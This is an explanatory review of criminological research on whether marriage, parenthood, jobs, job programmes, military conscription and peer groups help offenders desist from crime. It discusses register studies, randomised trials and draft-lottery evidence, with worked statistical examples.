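If marriage works through informal social control, it should matter whether the spouse disapproves of crime. Women are at a disadvantage because far more men than women offend, so women are more likely than men to marry someone with a criminal record. Sampson, Laub and Wimer wrote that men marry "up" and women marry "down" in this respect. Women may also have less to gain from marriage, since friends and family already tend to watch them more closely.

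Monsbakken, Lyngstad and Skardhamar (2012), in *Crime and the transition to marriage*, studied 117,882 women and 120,912 men from the same Norwegian registers, along with their spouses' criminal records. Offending fell before the wedding for both sexes, but more for men. Marrying someone with a recent record did not reduce offending, although there were some signs that couples with similar histories stopped offending together. This may be especially true of drug users, who can help each other get clean if both want to.

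Other research on partners' criminal records is less consistent. Monsbakken and colleagues cite a Danish register study by Andersen, Andersen and Skov, which found that men were less likely to reduce their offending if their wives, or their wives' close relatives, had criminal records. But Farrington and West found that it made no difference to English men's offending whether they married a convicted woman, and in the Glueck data the apparent effect of marriage remained after adjustment for the wife's criminality.

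Even the Danish result has two possible explanations. A law-abiding wife may keep her husband from offending, or a man who has already stopped offending may find it easier to marry a law-abiding woman. The second seems quite likely, because men with and without criminal records marry at similar rates in Denmark but differ in whom they marry.

Several studies found no link between marriage and women's offending. A Dutch study found less crime among married people of both sexes, with the larger difference among men. Ryan King and colleagues took account of how likely each person was to marry, and found that marriage was associated with significantly less crime only among men who had a low chance of marrying and women who had a moderate one. Marriage may help most those who are least likely to marry. But Bjerk worries that something else may have changed first in the lives of men who married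 despite being unlikely to.

### Having a child

Many researchers have proposed that parenthood matters more than marriage for women. Most earlier statistical studies, however, found little or no effect of motherhood on crime, and the results for fathers were mixed. Most of these studies were small. The Washington records cover more than a million parents and date each alleged offence, so Massenkoff and Rose could examine arrests in each 30-day period from three years before a first birth to three years after.

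To separate the effect of parenthood from that of ageing, the study compared each group of parents with people who had their first child one to five years later. For example, a woman who gives birth at 21 is compared with women of the same age who will give birth between 22 and 26. Each of those women drops out of the comparison nine months before her own child is born.

effect of a birth = change in the parents' arrests − change in the later parents' arrests at the same ages

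Younger mothers have higher arrest rates than women who wait, but the two groups' rates moved in parallel in the years before the pregnancy. The younger mothers' arrests for property crime, drugs, drink-driving and vandalism then fell by nearly 100 per cent by the end of the pregnancy. They rose somewhat after the birth, but stayed at about half their earlier level for the three years the comparison covers.

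The timing makes it unlikely that the women had decided to settle down before they became pregnant. Arrests were flat until conception, and the largest monthly drop came seven months before the birth, when almost all women know they are pregnant. Couples who plan a child often need several months to conceive, so if the decision itself had reduced crime, arrests should have started to fall earlier. The results were similar for teenage mothers, although 78 per cent of their pregnancies are unintended, according to surveys. However, the study includes only women who carried their pregnancies to term, and women who had abortions may have behaved differently.

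Pregnancy also has physical effects, and police may treat a visibly pregnant woman differently, so fathers provide a clearer test of the effect of social bonds. Their arrests for the same offences fell by about 30 per cent during the pregnancy and remained about 20 per cent lower over the next three years. Most of the drop came six or seven months before the birth, when many men would have just learned of the pregnancy. The share of first-time fathers arrested for a drug offence fell from 1.7 per cent in the year before the pregnancy to 1.2 per cent in the year after the birth.

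A man who leaves Washington disappears from its arrest records, which could look like desistance. To check this, Massenkoff and Rose looked at 69,900 fathers who committed a driving offence in the state four or five years after the birth, and so were probably still living there. Their drug arrests had fallen by a similar amount.

Comparing parents of stillborn children with parents whose child lived comes closer to a natural experiment. Parents of stillborn children have also been through most of a pregnancy and the decisions that led to it, but do not have a child to raise. Before the pregnancy, arrests of unmarried fathers in the two groups followed similar paths. Afterwards, the chance of arrest in any six months fell by about one percentage point more among fathers whose child had lived, a difference equal to 17 per cent of the average. For unmarried mothers the difference was 0.7 points.

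There were only about 500 stillbirths a year, so these estimates are rough. Grief could also lead some bereaved parents to drink or use drugs, which would make parenthood look more beneficial than it is. The results were similar when Massenkoff and Rose left out the first six months, although grief can last much longer.

Nearly all of the lasting decline came from unmarried parents, who had more arrests to begin with. Married parents' arrests returned to their earlier level within a few years. This fits poorly with the idea that a wife's supervision is what restrains men. Other research finds that only 18 per cent of unmarried couples still live together five years after a birth, yet the fathers' arrests did not rise again over the three years.

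Massenkoff and Rose think that having a child permanently changes what people want. They support this by comparing first and second births among parents who had both during the study. Fathers' arrests fell by 25 to 30 per cent after the first child and stayed down, but fell only briefly around the second. If parents offended less only because babies take up time and money, a second baby should have had a similar effect. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because fear of losing a child by going to prison could produce the same pattern without any change in a father's wishes or character. A second child may add little to that fear.

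Those figures leave out domestic violence, which moved in the opposite direction. Monthly arrests of first-time fathers for domestic violence rose from fewer than 10 per 10,000 men just before the pregnancy to about 15 just after the birth. Eight per cent of unmarried fathers were arrested for it within two years. Some of the rise may reflect more reporting, but 3.1 per cent of mothers in a national survey reported physical violence in the year after a birth, compared with 1.7 per cent during pregnancy. Fathers of liveborn children also had more domestic violence arrests than fathers of stillborn children.

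The increase cancels out about half of the fall in men's other arrests, which may be why earlier studies that counted all offences together found little effect of fatherhood. "Desistance" is also an odd word for some of these men, because a father who gives up selling drugs and starts hitting his partner is still offending.

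## Employment and job programmes

People with jobs generally commit less crime than people without them, but, as with marriage, those who find steady work may already have been changing. Researchers can test this more directly for jobs than for marriage, because they can offer jobs at random. In most of these trials, temporary jobs greatly raised employment for a while but did little to reduce reoffending. Studies of ordinary jobs find that offending falls before people start work rather than after. Yet people released from prison when well-paid jobs are plentiful reoffend less, so work may help under conditions that most programmes don't create.

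### What a job might change

Suppose Frank, the invented burglar, takes a warehouse job at 24. His wages might replace the money he makes from stealing. Early shifts might get him to bed sober on weeknights. He might also spend his days with people who don't steal. Doleac (2023), in *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*, separates these three mechanisms because they lead to different predictions:

| How the job reduces crime | Effect of higher pay | Effect of cash aid without work | Effect of working alongside other offenders |
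|---|---|---|---|
| Legal income | Less crime | Less crime, as with wages | Less crime, if the pay is good |
| Filled time | Little difference | Probably none | Less crime |
| Different company | Little difference | Probably none | No benefit, or more crime |

Sampson and Laub's theory adds that a lasting job should restrain people more than a short one.

Steady work was associated with less crime among the Glueck men. But Skardhamar and Savolainen (2012), in *Does employment contribute to desistance?*, point out that Sampson and Laub's original measure of job stability included work habits, such as how reliable a man's employer found him, so it described the man as much as the job. Sampson and Laub later avoided this problem by comparing the same men in and out of work, but other comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. In one, repeat offenders were more likely to commit property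 crimes in months when they had jobs, perhaps because they could steal from their workplaces.

### Supported work in the 1970s

The National Supported Work Demonstration, which began in 1975, offered minimum-wage jobs to people who had trouble finding work, including recently released prisoners, drug users in treatment and school dropouts with delinquency records. Participants typically worked in construction or manufacturing for 12 to 18 months, in supervised crews of eight to ten. Supervisors gradually raised their expectations until the work resembled an ordinary job.

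In 2000 the sociologist Christopher Uggen reanalysed the results of a job programme for more than 3,000 participants with arrest records in nine cities. The programme had randomly assigned them to receive a job offer or not, and interviewers asked about their work, crimes and arrests every nine months for up to three years. According to CrimeSolutions, the National Institute of Justice's register of evaluated programmes, the two groups did not differ overall in the number of arrests or the time until the first arrest. But among participants over 26, those with a job offer reported less crime and fewer arrests than those without one, while younger participants showed no such benefit.

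Uggen's result has been influential because it seems to explain why job programmes often disappoint. On this account, many offenders may want to stop by their late twenties, and a job then gives them a way to do it. Doleac adds that the programme reduced self-reported arrests for crimes such as burglary and robbery but not drug use, which fits the idea that legal income replaces illegal income.

However, many participants dropped out of the interviews, and random assignment can't keep two groups alike if different kinds of people leave each one. For example, a programme might have no effect, so that 40 of 100 older men offered jobs reoffend, as do 40 of 100 not offered jobs. If 20 of the reoffenders who were offered jobs avoid the interviewer, perhaps from embarrassment, the researcher will find reoffending rates of 25 per cent (20 out of 80) among the men offered jobs and 40 per cent among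 the others, and the programme will appear to work. Dropout could equally hide a real benefit.

Nguyen, Thomas and Tostlebe (2023), in *Revisiting the relationship between age, employment, and recidivism*, closely reproduced Uggen's figures but found that the age difference was statistically significant only at the three-year follow-up. This timing is odd if wages or working hours restrained the older men, because the jobs lasted 18 months at most. Minor flaws in the data could also overturn the result. They did not find the same pattern in three other programmes for former offenders.

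Summer job programmes also suggest that work can reduce offending among teenagers, not only among older people. Boston, Chicago and New York have more applicants than places, so they allocate the jobs by lottery. Ludwig and Schnepel (2024), in *Does nothing stop a bullet like a job?*, report that these jobs reduced violent crime by up to 50 per cent in some studies. The teenagers who gained most economically were not the ones whose violence fell most, so income is probably not the main reason for the fall. However, many of these teenagers may never have offended repeatedly, in which case the jobs prevented criminal careers rather than ended them.

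### Transitional jobs

Later programmes for released prisoners offered transitional jobs, which are temporary, paid jobs with help finding a permanent one. The jobs are meant to teach habits such as arriving on time and taking instructions. Evaluators followed participants through government records instead of interviews, so they had much less trouble with people dropping out of the studies.

The Center for Employment Opportunities (CEO) in New York put former prisoners into crews of about six, who worked for city and state agencies seven hours a day, four days a week. It paid them at the end of each working day. A trial of the programme enrolled 977 people in 2004 and 2005 and offered the control group only a short class and a room with computers and fax machines for job hunting. MDRC, the research organisation that ran the trial, reports in *More Than a Job* (2012) that employment rose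 substantially at first, but the gain faded. Reoffending fell over three years, and the most promising results were among people who had enrolled soon after leaving prison.

Ludwig and Schnepel suspect that the fall in reoffending was a false positive. They describe it as a hint of a reduction in minor crimes, which passed a significance test only at the 10 per cent level and was one of 13 outcomes. If the programme had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass such a test is:

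1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.75

The outcomes probably overlap, because people who go back to prison have often been arrested first. The true chance is therefore lower, but still high enough to make a second trial necessary.

The Transitional Jobs Reentry Demonstration enrolled 1,813 people in Chicago, Detroit, Milwaukee and Minneapolis-St Paul, all within three months of their release, the period when the New York programme had seemed most useful. Participants worked 30 to 40 hours a week at the minimum wage, in places such as recycling plants and charity shops. Valentine and Redcross (2015) report in *Transitional jobs after release from prison* that the programmes greatly increased employment while the jobs lasted, but did not help people find other work and did not reduce reoffending. The control group had more job-search help than the one in New York, which makes the comparison harder, but ordinary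 job-search help is unlikely to have cut crime enough to hide a large effect.

This trial counts especially against the theory that work reduces crime by filling time. According to Redcross et al. (2010), police arrested about a third of each group, and arrests did not fall even in the period when the programme group was much more likely to be working. Low take-up can't explain the result, since most people offered transitional jobs take them. The theory's defenders could still argue that the jobs filled the wrong hours, since Ludwig and Schnepel note that violence in the United States is concentrated in the evenings and at weekends.

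Low pay may be part of the problem. Philip Cook and colleagues (2015) ran a trial of an intensive re-entry programme in Milwaukee that included a transitional job. The median participant earned $2,690, compared with $462 in the control group. At the ninety-fifth percentile of earnings, the gap was only about $1,100. For most people, then, the programme added perhaps a couple of thousand dollars, which may not be enough to make them give up an illegal income. Ludwig and Schnepel see hints that the programme reduced rearrests, whereas Doleac lists it among those with little or no effect.

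Transitional jobs often put people who have just left prison to work alongside others in the same position, and Doleac suggests that bad influences in these groups might cancel out the benefits of working. The trials can't separate the effect of these influences from that of low pay, because the same jobs tend to have both problems.

### The exception in Indianapolis

The Enhanced Transitional Jobs Demonstration tested seven programmes designed to improve on these results. Three were for people leaving prison. MDRC's *New Perspectives on Creating Jobs* reports that in the last year of a 30-month follow-up, when nearly all the temporary jobs had ended, 64 per cent of participants worked at some point, compared with 60 per cent of the control group, and participants earned about $700 more. These gains are small, but better than those in earlier trials.

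Doleac identifies RecycleForce in Indianapolis as the only one of the seven programmes that improved both employment and recidivism. It was also the only one in which a private employer, a social enterprise, hired participants directly and could keep them on after the original period, so they may not have thought of their jobs as temporary. Sampson and Laub's theory would predict this result, which also matches a Dutch study in which young men hired directly by an employer reduced their offending more than those hired through an agency. The Dutch result could reflect selection, because firms may prefer to hire directly men they already trust, but RecycleForce's participants were in a randomised trial.

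RecycleForce also offered help with debts, education and other support, so permanence may not have made the difference. But the extra services alone seem an unlikely explanation, because several large trials of programmes that combined many services for released prisoners found no benefit, and in some of them reoffending rose. Earlier studies that compared participants with similar non-participants had suggested that such programmes worked, but these matched comparisons can mislead when motivated people are more likely to sign up.

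One success out of seven could also be luck. But MDRC found that the three programmes for released prisoners, taken together, reduced imprisonment among participants with a higher risk of reoffending. The Department of Labor's *The Enhanced Transitional Jobs Demonstration* (2016) had earlier found that two of the three appeared to reduce recidivism, mostly among people at the highest risk. Perhaps the other trials enrolled too many people who would have stopped offending anyway. A new trial in which employers hire participants directly into open-ended jobs would test the theory better than reanalysing the old data.

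### Before the first day of work

Trials test the effect of being offered a job by a programme, but most people who desist find their own jobs and may value them more. To study such jobs, Skardhamar and Savolainen (2014), in *Changes in criminal offending around the time of job entry*, used Norwegian records on 783 men with repeated convictions who found stable work between 2001 and 2006. Most had stopped offending before they started the job, and their offending did not fall further afterwards. Fewer than 2 per cent found work while still actively offending and then offended much less, as the turning-point theory predicts.

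The 2012 version of the study, which used a larger sample of 1,063 men, describes the pattern in more detail. Each man had at least five felony convictions between 1992 and 2000, had barely worked from 1998 to 2000, and then found a job that lasted at least six months. They were about 35 on average when they started. Skardhamar and Savolainen followed them month by month for up to three years on either side of that date:

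| Share of the men | Offending before the job | Offending after the job |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | Low, after a slight early decline | Low |
| About 25% | High, then a steep fall | A slight, brief rise, then low |
| 2% | Highest of all, but falling | Continued to fall |

Even the very small group of men who seem to fit the turning-point theory had begun to offend less before starting work. In 2012 Skardhamar and Savolainen thought these men better fitted the view that a job can help someone who has already begun to change.

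Like the Norwegian marriage study, this study had no comparison group, which here would have been similar men who stayed out of work. Some of the 73 per cent might have gone back to crime without jobs. A little evidence supports this. Only 38 per cent of the men were employed three years after starting, and losing a job was associated with a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the monthly risk of offending.

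But the order of events matters here too, because a man may lose his job after he starts offending again. *A Time-Sensitive Analysis of the Work-Crime Relationship for Young People*, by Lee, uses monthly self-reports from 1,170 young men in the Pathways to Desistance study. These include crimes that the Norwegian records miss. Offences that bring in money, such as selling drugs and handling stolen goods, fell sharply in the months before the men started work and did not fall further afterwards, even in the kinds of jobs that theorists expect to reduce crime. Offending then rose sharply before the job ended. Some men may have lost their jobs because of their crimes, while drinking or drug use could have led others both to offend and to stop working.

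These results show that starting work seldom triggers desistance. Jobs may still matter, because the prospect of a job can affect someone who does not have one yet. For example, a man might stop stealing because he has heard that a local factory is hiring and doesn't want another arrest before he applies. Lee raises this possibility, which would produce the pattern found in the Norwegian and American data.

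In a study that Doleac describes, a French-led team of Roberto Galbiati, Aurélie Ouss and Arnaud Philippe found some evidence that hope can reduce reoffending. They compared periods with different amounts of news about jobs, such as reports of a factory opening, while holding constant the number of jobs available. Prisoners released just before good news reoffended less. Bad news made no difference, and neither did good news shortly before release, which did not reach people in prison. If the benefit came from relatives finding work, news before release should have helped too. Doleac concludes that hope has an effect of its own.

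### Release into a good job market

Prisoners have little control over the local economy when they are released, so differences in job markets provide a natural experiment. Steven Raphael and David Weiman found that people released when local unemployment was low reoffended less. Later studies by Kevin Schnepel and Crystal Yang found that strong markets for low-skilled workers reduce recidivism, and that well-paid jobs account for the effect. Schnepel looked at openings in fields such as construction and manufacturing.

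Good job markets may reduce reoffending where transitional jobs do not, simply because the work pays better. An ordinary employer is also less likely to put someone in a crew of recently released prisoners, and the job need not end after six months. Doleac also mentions the possibility that in a good market a prisoner's friends and family are more likely to be working and can help support him. The labour-market studies measure all these effects together. They also include people who were encouraged because work was available but never got one of the well-paid jobs.

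If jobs reduce crime through pay, giving people money should also reduce it. The largest test was the Transitional Aid Research Project of 1976, which enrolled more than 4,000 people leaving prison in Texas and Georgia. It gave some of them cash for up to six months, worth about half of what they would have earned in a job. The payments had no detectable effect on reoffending. But the payments stopped when a recipient found work, and recipients worked less. If both income and work reduce crime, the extra money may have reduced reoffending while the drop in work increased it.

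Other studies of financial help are more encouraging, especially for property crime. A smaller trial in Baltimore, with about 400 people at high risk of committing theft, found suggestive evidence of fewer arrests for theft but no change in other crimes. In Uruguay, property crime on the day of release disappeared after the government more than tripled the money it gave people leaving prison, and did not rise on the following days. Yang found that people who could get welfare and food stamps on release were about 10 per cent less likely to return to prison within a year. Studies of food stamps alone have had mixed results. One found that a lifetime ban in Florida increased financially motivated crime among drug traffickers, while two others found no effect of such bans on reoffending.

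Higher minimum wages have had mixed results as well. Amanda Agan and Michael Makowsky found that people released from prison were less likely to return where the minimum wage was higher, mainly because they committed fewer property and drug offences. But people can also lose their jobs when the minimum wage rises. In a smaller survey, workers with a history of gang membership who were already earning the minimum wage reported less employment and more crime after it rose.

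Income therefore seems to explain part of the benefit of a good job market, at least for crimes that people commit for money. It probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because Yang also found fewer violent offences where low-skilled wages were higher, and most studies of cash aid find no effect on violence.

### Work and violence in Chicago

Ludwig and Schnepel argue that jobs and cash generally do little to reduce violence because most violence is not about money. They cite an analysis of 20 years of American murders that classified 77 per cent as expressive, meaning the killer mainly wanted to hurt the victim, often in anger.

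READI Chicago offered men 18 months of subsidised work and referrals for problems such as housing and addiction. It also provided group cognitive behavioural therapy, which taught them to slow down and reconsider their reactions during a conflict. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 2,456 men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. The men had been arrested more than 17 times on average, and 35 per cent had been shot. In the 20 months after assignment, there were more than 11 shooting or homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group.

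Fifty-five per cent of the men offered a place attended at least once, and those who stayed active worked in 75 per cent of the weeks available to them. The programme had no detectable effect on the main outcome, an index that combined arrests for shootings and homicides, arrests for other serious violence, and the men's own injuries and deaths from such attacks. Participants had 64 per cent fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Bhatt and colleagues adjusted for having tested three outcomes. Arrests for other serious violence were 13 per cent higher, though that estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

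Among men whom local outreach workers had referred, participation reduced arrests for shootings and homicides by 79 per cent and victimisations by 45 per cent. Men referred by a computer algorithm, or on leaving jail or prison, did not show the same improvement. Bhatt and colleagues had planned this comparison before the trial, and the drop in arrests remained significant after adjustment.

Staff often said that they had passed over men who were at high risk but not "ready" to change their lives. Readiness alone does not seem to explain why men in the programme did well, because outreach workers chose the control group in the same way and its members were presumably just as ready. Readiness was also not enough to predict who would benefit, since violence fell only among the outreach referrals whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk.

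The READI trial cannot show how much of the effect was due to the job, because nobody received only the therapy or only the work. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2025) cites other randomised trials in which community programmes based on behavioural science reduced violence. The therapy may account for most of the effect in READI too, with the wage mainly giving men a reason to attend.

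## Military service

Military service gives a young man a job, a wage and a strict routine, and takes him away from home. Some of the men in the Glueck study named it as their turning point, and it was associated with better careers afterwards. But studies that use random assignment seldom find that service reduces crime. It increased crime in Argentina and Sweden, and findings from Denmark conflict on whether it helped young offenders.

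### The Boston veterans

A delinquent from a poor part of Boston who joined the army in the 1940s left behind the friends he stole with, and if the army sent him overseas, he couldn't go home at weekends. Sergeants told him when to get up and punished him if he didn't. His reform-school record also mattered less. *Turning Points in Life (1991)* describes the military as a world in which a man's past has no importance. The study used four long-term samples of American men born between 1904 and 1930, who recalled military service itself, rather than war in general, as the experience that had changed their lives.

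The GI Bill, a 1944 law, paid for veterans' education and training after discharge, so a man who had left school early could learn a trade.

Sampson and Laub (1996) found in *Socioeconomic achievement in the life course of disadvantaged men* that overseas duty and GI Bill training were associated with better and steadier jobs among the Boston men. The benefits of the GI Bill were larger for men with a delinquent record, perhaps because they would otherwise have had the most trouble finding good work.

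However, these outcomes are mainly occupational and economic, and a better job doesn't always mean less crime. Selection is also a problem. The GI Bill excluded men with dishonourable discharges, so those who used it had got through the army without serious trouble and then chosen to study. Such men might have done fairly well without it.

In within-individual comparisons, Sampson and Laub found that military service was associated with less crime. But a soldier has few chances to burgle houses, and military courts may deal with offenses he commits on base, so a clean civilian record during service is weak evidence of how he will behave after he leaves.

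### Argentina's lottery

Argentina had conscription from 1901 to 1995. Every year, officials drew a thousand numbered balls from a drum in public, one for each combination of the last three digits of a man's identity number. Men whose lottery number was above a cutoff had to serve if they passed a medical examination. They served one year in the army or air force, or two in the navy.

Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2011) used this lottery to study men born between 1958 and 1962. Comparing men who served with men who didn't would be misleading, partly because some richer families used influence to get their sons declared unfit. Nobody could influence the draw, so the researchers compared all men above the cutoff with all men below it, whether or not the men served. The share ever prosecuted or convicted in the adult courts was 0.18 percentage points higher among men above the cutoff.

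That figure understates the effect of serving, because some men above the cutoff failed the medical and some below it served anyway. A number above the cutoff raised the chance of serving by 66 percentage points rather than 100. So:

effect of serving = difference in criminal records ÷ difference in the share who served

0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.27 percentage points

Military service raised the chance of a criminal record from about 6.8 per cent to 7.07 per cent, a relative increase of about 4 per cent. The effect is small, but the estimate is fairly precise.

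The division is valid only if a man's lottery number affects his crime solely through military service. A high number might also affect it by demoralising him or leading him to bribe a doctor. Galiani and colleagues checked this with men born in 1976, who drew numbers in May 1994 but never served, because the government abolished conscription that August. Those with high numbers were no more likely to have criminal records. This supports the assumption, although these men had only three months to worry about the draft or try to avoid it.

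Like any draft-lottery estimate, this estimate excludes volunteers. It also provides little evidence about desistance, since the data don't identify men who had already offended. More than nine in ten of these men never got a criminal record.

Galiani and colleagues suspect that conscription increases crime by delaying men's entry into the job market. Property crime and white-collar crime rose, but there was no clear increase in murder or weapons offences. The effect was also larger for men eligible for the navy, who lost two years of work instead of one. Yet conscription seems to have reduced earnings by less than 1 per cent two decades later. A loss that small could hardly explain the extra crime, unless the men lost much more when they were young or the loss fell mostly on a few of them.

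### Sweden's draft officers

Sweden tested men at 18 instead of drafting them by lottery, and those with the best scores were the most likely to serve. Such men probably commit less crime anyway, so simply comparing men who served with men who didn't would make military service look better than it is. To avoid this bias, Hjalmarsson and Lindquist (2019), in *The Causal Effect of Military Conscription on Crime*, used the draft board's random assignment of men to the officers who reviewed their results, some of whom sent more men into service than others.

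Suppose a strict officer and a lenient one each review 100 men. The strict officer sends 80 into service and the lenient one sends 60. The men were assigned to officers at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If courts later convict 12 of the strict officer's men and 10 of the lenient officer's, the 20 additional conscripts account for the two additional convicted men. Service would have raised those conscripts' chance of conviction by 10 percentage points (2 ÷ 20).

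This method measures the effect of service on borderline men, whom one officer would send and another would not. It assumes that officers affect crime only by deciding who serves. If strict officers also gave men worse postings, the estimate would mix the effect of serving with the effect of the posting.

Hjalmarsson (2022) reports in *Social Policies as Crime Control* that military service raised the probability of a later conviction by 32 per cent among men who went through the draft in the 1990s. The increase appeared between the ages of 23 and 30 and across several types of crime. It came mainly from men who had grown up in poorer households and men who had offended before they served, the groups that conscription is supposed to steer away from crime.

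In a column for VoxEU, Hjalmarsson and Lindquist report large reductions in some kinds of crime among the same men during service, especially drug and alcohol offences and traffic crimes. A researcher who compared only the years in and out of service might conclude that the army had reformed them. This may partly explain the Boston results.

Hjalmarsson and Lindquist propose two explanations for the later rise in crime. Military service harmed the careers of disadvantaged men, who earned less afterwards and claimed more unemployment and welfare benefits, while it raised the incomes of men from better-off backgrounds. Service also brought some recruits into close contact with other recruits who were a bad influence. In their 2019 article, they attribute much of the increase in crime to these peers. In their earlier working paper, *The Causal Effect of Military Conscription on Crime and the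 Labor Market* (2016), they had called the evidence on peers only suggestive, and Hjalmarsson used the same word in 2022. That caution seems right, because random assignment to an officer shows the effect of service as a whole but doesn't by itself show how much of it came from the other recruits.

A later Swedish study points more towards job prospects. Daniel Almén's thesis, *Societal Impacts of Modern Conscription*, used a sudden cut in the size of the military in 2004 as a natural experiment. By then Sweden conscripted only a small, motivated and carefully selected group. Service did not raise the share of men who were convicted, but it increased the number of convictions, mainly for theft. Almén found some evidence that worse job prospects were responsible, and none that military life itself makes men antisocial.

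### The Danish disagreement

Denmark also has a draft lottery, in which men with low numbers have to serve. Albæk, Leth-Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *Does Peacetime Military Service Affect Crime?*, studied 11,563 eligible men born in 1964 and living in the east of the country. Of these, 956 had been convicted of offences committed at ages 15 to 17. From 1982 to 1990, service reduced property crime in this group by about 0.4 offences per man, or about 30 per cent. It had no detectable effect on their violent crime, or on crime by men without early convictions.

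The nine years include the time the men spent in service, when they had less opportunity to steal. To find out whether the effect lasted, Albæk and colleagues estimated it separately for each year before and after the men enrolled:

| Year, relative to the start of service | Change in the chance of committing a property crime (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | −15 | No |
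| One year before | −13 | No |
| First year | −22 | Yes |
| Second year | −16 | Yes |
| Third year | −11 | Yes |
| Fourth year | −11 | Yes |
| Fifth year | −11 | Only at the 10 per cent level |
| Sixth year | −4 | No |
| Seventh year | −1 | No |
| Eighth year | +1 | No |

Regular service lasted between three and twelve months, so confinement to barracks cannot explain a reduction in crime in the third or fourth year. Albæk and colleagues suggest that the military changed the men's attitude to crime, since it did not improve their education or employment. This is the best evidence from the draft studies that service can help offenders stop.

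This evidence is fragile, however. The estimates for the years before service are about as large as those for the second to fifth years, even though service can't affect crime that came before it. Albæk and colleagues are reassured that the earlier estimates are not statistically significant, but with only 956 men, the lottery may by chance have called up some who were already stealing less. The overall reduction also stops being statistically significant when the study period extends beyond 1990. Albæk and colleagues think this is because crime falls so much with age, which is plausible, but the result still depends on when the study period ends.

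Lyk-Jensen (2018), in an article also called *Does peacetime military service affect crime?*, used the same lottery and found no effect on crime, even among juvenile offenders. The study covered all eligible Danish men born between 1976 and 1983 and counted only convictions after service. The results may therefore differ because the earlier study included the months in uniform, because its sample was small, or because of a real change between the two generations. Lyk-Jensen's result deserves more weight on desistance because it draws on many more men and excludes the months when the army kept them occupied.

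Service made young offenders worse in Sweden, but neither study found this effect. One reason may be that Danish conscripts with poor prospects lost less by serving. *The Opportunity Costs of Mandatory Military Service* (Bingley, Lundborg and Lyk-Jensen, 2020) found that service cost high-ability Danish men about $23,000 in lifetime earnings and low-ability men nothing.

### What might explain the difference

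Combat is one possible reason why military service can increase crime. The United States held draft lotteries by date of birth during the Vietnam War, so Lindo and Stoecker, in *Drawn into Violence*, could use prisoners' birth dates to estimate the effect of service. Among white men, service raised the probability of being in prison for a violent crime in 1979 by 0.34 percentage points, but lowered the probability for non-violent crime. Exposure to violence could explain this pattern, but Hjalmarsson notes that a study of Australian Vietnam veterans found no comparable rise in violence. Combat also can't explain why conscription increased crime in peacetime Sweden. In Argentina, conscription increased crime among peacetime conscripts too, although the effect seems to have been larger for those called up during the Malvinas (Falklands) War.

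One weakness of the Vietnam estimates is that the draft may have affected men who never served. Wang and Flores-Lagunes (2021), in *Conscription and Military Service*, allowed for this by calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single figure. They found weak evidence that the draft itself increased imprisonment for violent crimes among men in one birth cohort who avoided it. They also found that service increased imprisonment for violent and non-violent crimes among white volunteers in some cohorts.

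Choosing to enlist evidently did not protect all the Vietnam volunteers, though many people would expect volunteers to benefit more than conscripts. A volunteer may have decided to change his life before he enlisted, and may work harder at a career he chose. *Post-9/11 War Deployments Increased Crime among Veterans* (Cesur, Sabia and Tekin, 2020) suggests that the problem has continued since the American draft ended. A volunteer army in peacetime might still do better, but the draft studies cannot test this.

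Benefits after discharge may better explain the Boston men's success. Hjalmarsson recommends that the Swedish military consider helping conscripts find jobs or courses when they leave, which is roughly what the GI Bill did. If conscription increases theft by setting back men's careers, free training should offset some of the harm. However, Vietnam veterans also had a GI Bill, and it improved their schooling without preventing the rise in violence. Training may do more to prevent crimes that men commit for money than to prevent violence.

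The effect of conscription on crime may also depend on the era, because a conscript falls further behind others his age when fewer of them serve. In Argentina, the effect was small and statistically insignificant among men born between 1929 and 1955, and larger among those born between 1958 and 1965, who reached draft age as conscription was declining. But the smaller share of men serving may not explain the difference, because the older men also served at 21 instead of 18, and their employers had to keep their jobs open.

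Military service also changes whom a recruit spends time with. A Boston boy whose friends were thieves might have found less criminal company among the ordinary Bostonians in the army. A Swedish recruit with few criminal friends at home could have met more offenders in the barracks. In the Danish sample, only about 9 per cent of the men who served had early convictions, so an offender in a typical unit would have served mostly with men who had none. Some units may still have had many offenders, and Hjalmarsson advises the Swedish military not to group its highest-risk recruits together.

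## Less time with delinquent peers

Offenders often commit crimes with friends, so losing touch with those friends may help them stop. In 1998 the criminologist Mark Warr argued that this is largely why marriage reduces crime. His evidence is weaker than it looks, and a later analysis of the same survey, which adjusted for changes in people's friends, still found that those in happy marriages were more likely to stop. The evidence that old associates draw people back into crime is better. In Charlotte, North Carolina, released prisoners were less likely to reoffend if more of their former neighbours were still in custody.

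### Warr's challenge

Sampson and Laub think a good marriage restrains a man because he doesn't want to lose it. Warr instead uses differential association, Edwin Sutherland's theory that people learn crime from those they spend time with. If Frank, the invented burglar, marries and stops stealing, Warr would say he stopped because he now spends his evenings at home instead of with friends who steal. His feelings about his wife would matter only if they kept him at home.

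Warr used the National Youth Survey, which began in 1977 with 1,725 Americans aged 11 to 17. Maume, Ousey and Beaver (2005), in *Cutting the Grass*, report that in the 1980 interviews the married respondents spent about half as much time with friends as the unmarried ones, a difference of about ten hours a week. They also had fewer delinquent friends. Married respondents reported less minor delinquency, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once Warr adjusted for these differences in friendships.

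People who are married at 15 to 21 are unusual, and a comparison at one point in time can't show that marriage changed anything. Warr therefore followed unmarried marijuana users from 1980 to 1983. Those who married were more likely to quit, but this link became negligible when he adjusted for changes in how many delinquent friends they had. He chose marijuana because few other offences in the survey were common enough for such a test.

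### How the test works

Warr's method is a mediation test, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. Suppose 200 men are alike except that half of them are married:

| | Still sees delinquent friends | No longer sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 75 men, 6 crimes each | 25 men, 2 crimes each |
| Married | 25 men, 5 crimes each | 75 men, 1 crime each |

The single men average 5 crimes a year and the married men 2, so marriage prevents 3 per man. Among men who see the same kind of friends, the married commit only 1 crime fewer than the single. Marriage prevents the other 2 by separating half of the men from their delinquent friends, since each man who is separated commits 4 fewer crimes a year.

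total effect of marriage = direct effect + effect through friends

3 = 1 + 2

Warr's claim is that the direct effect is close to zero.

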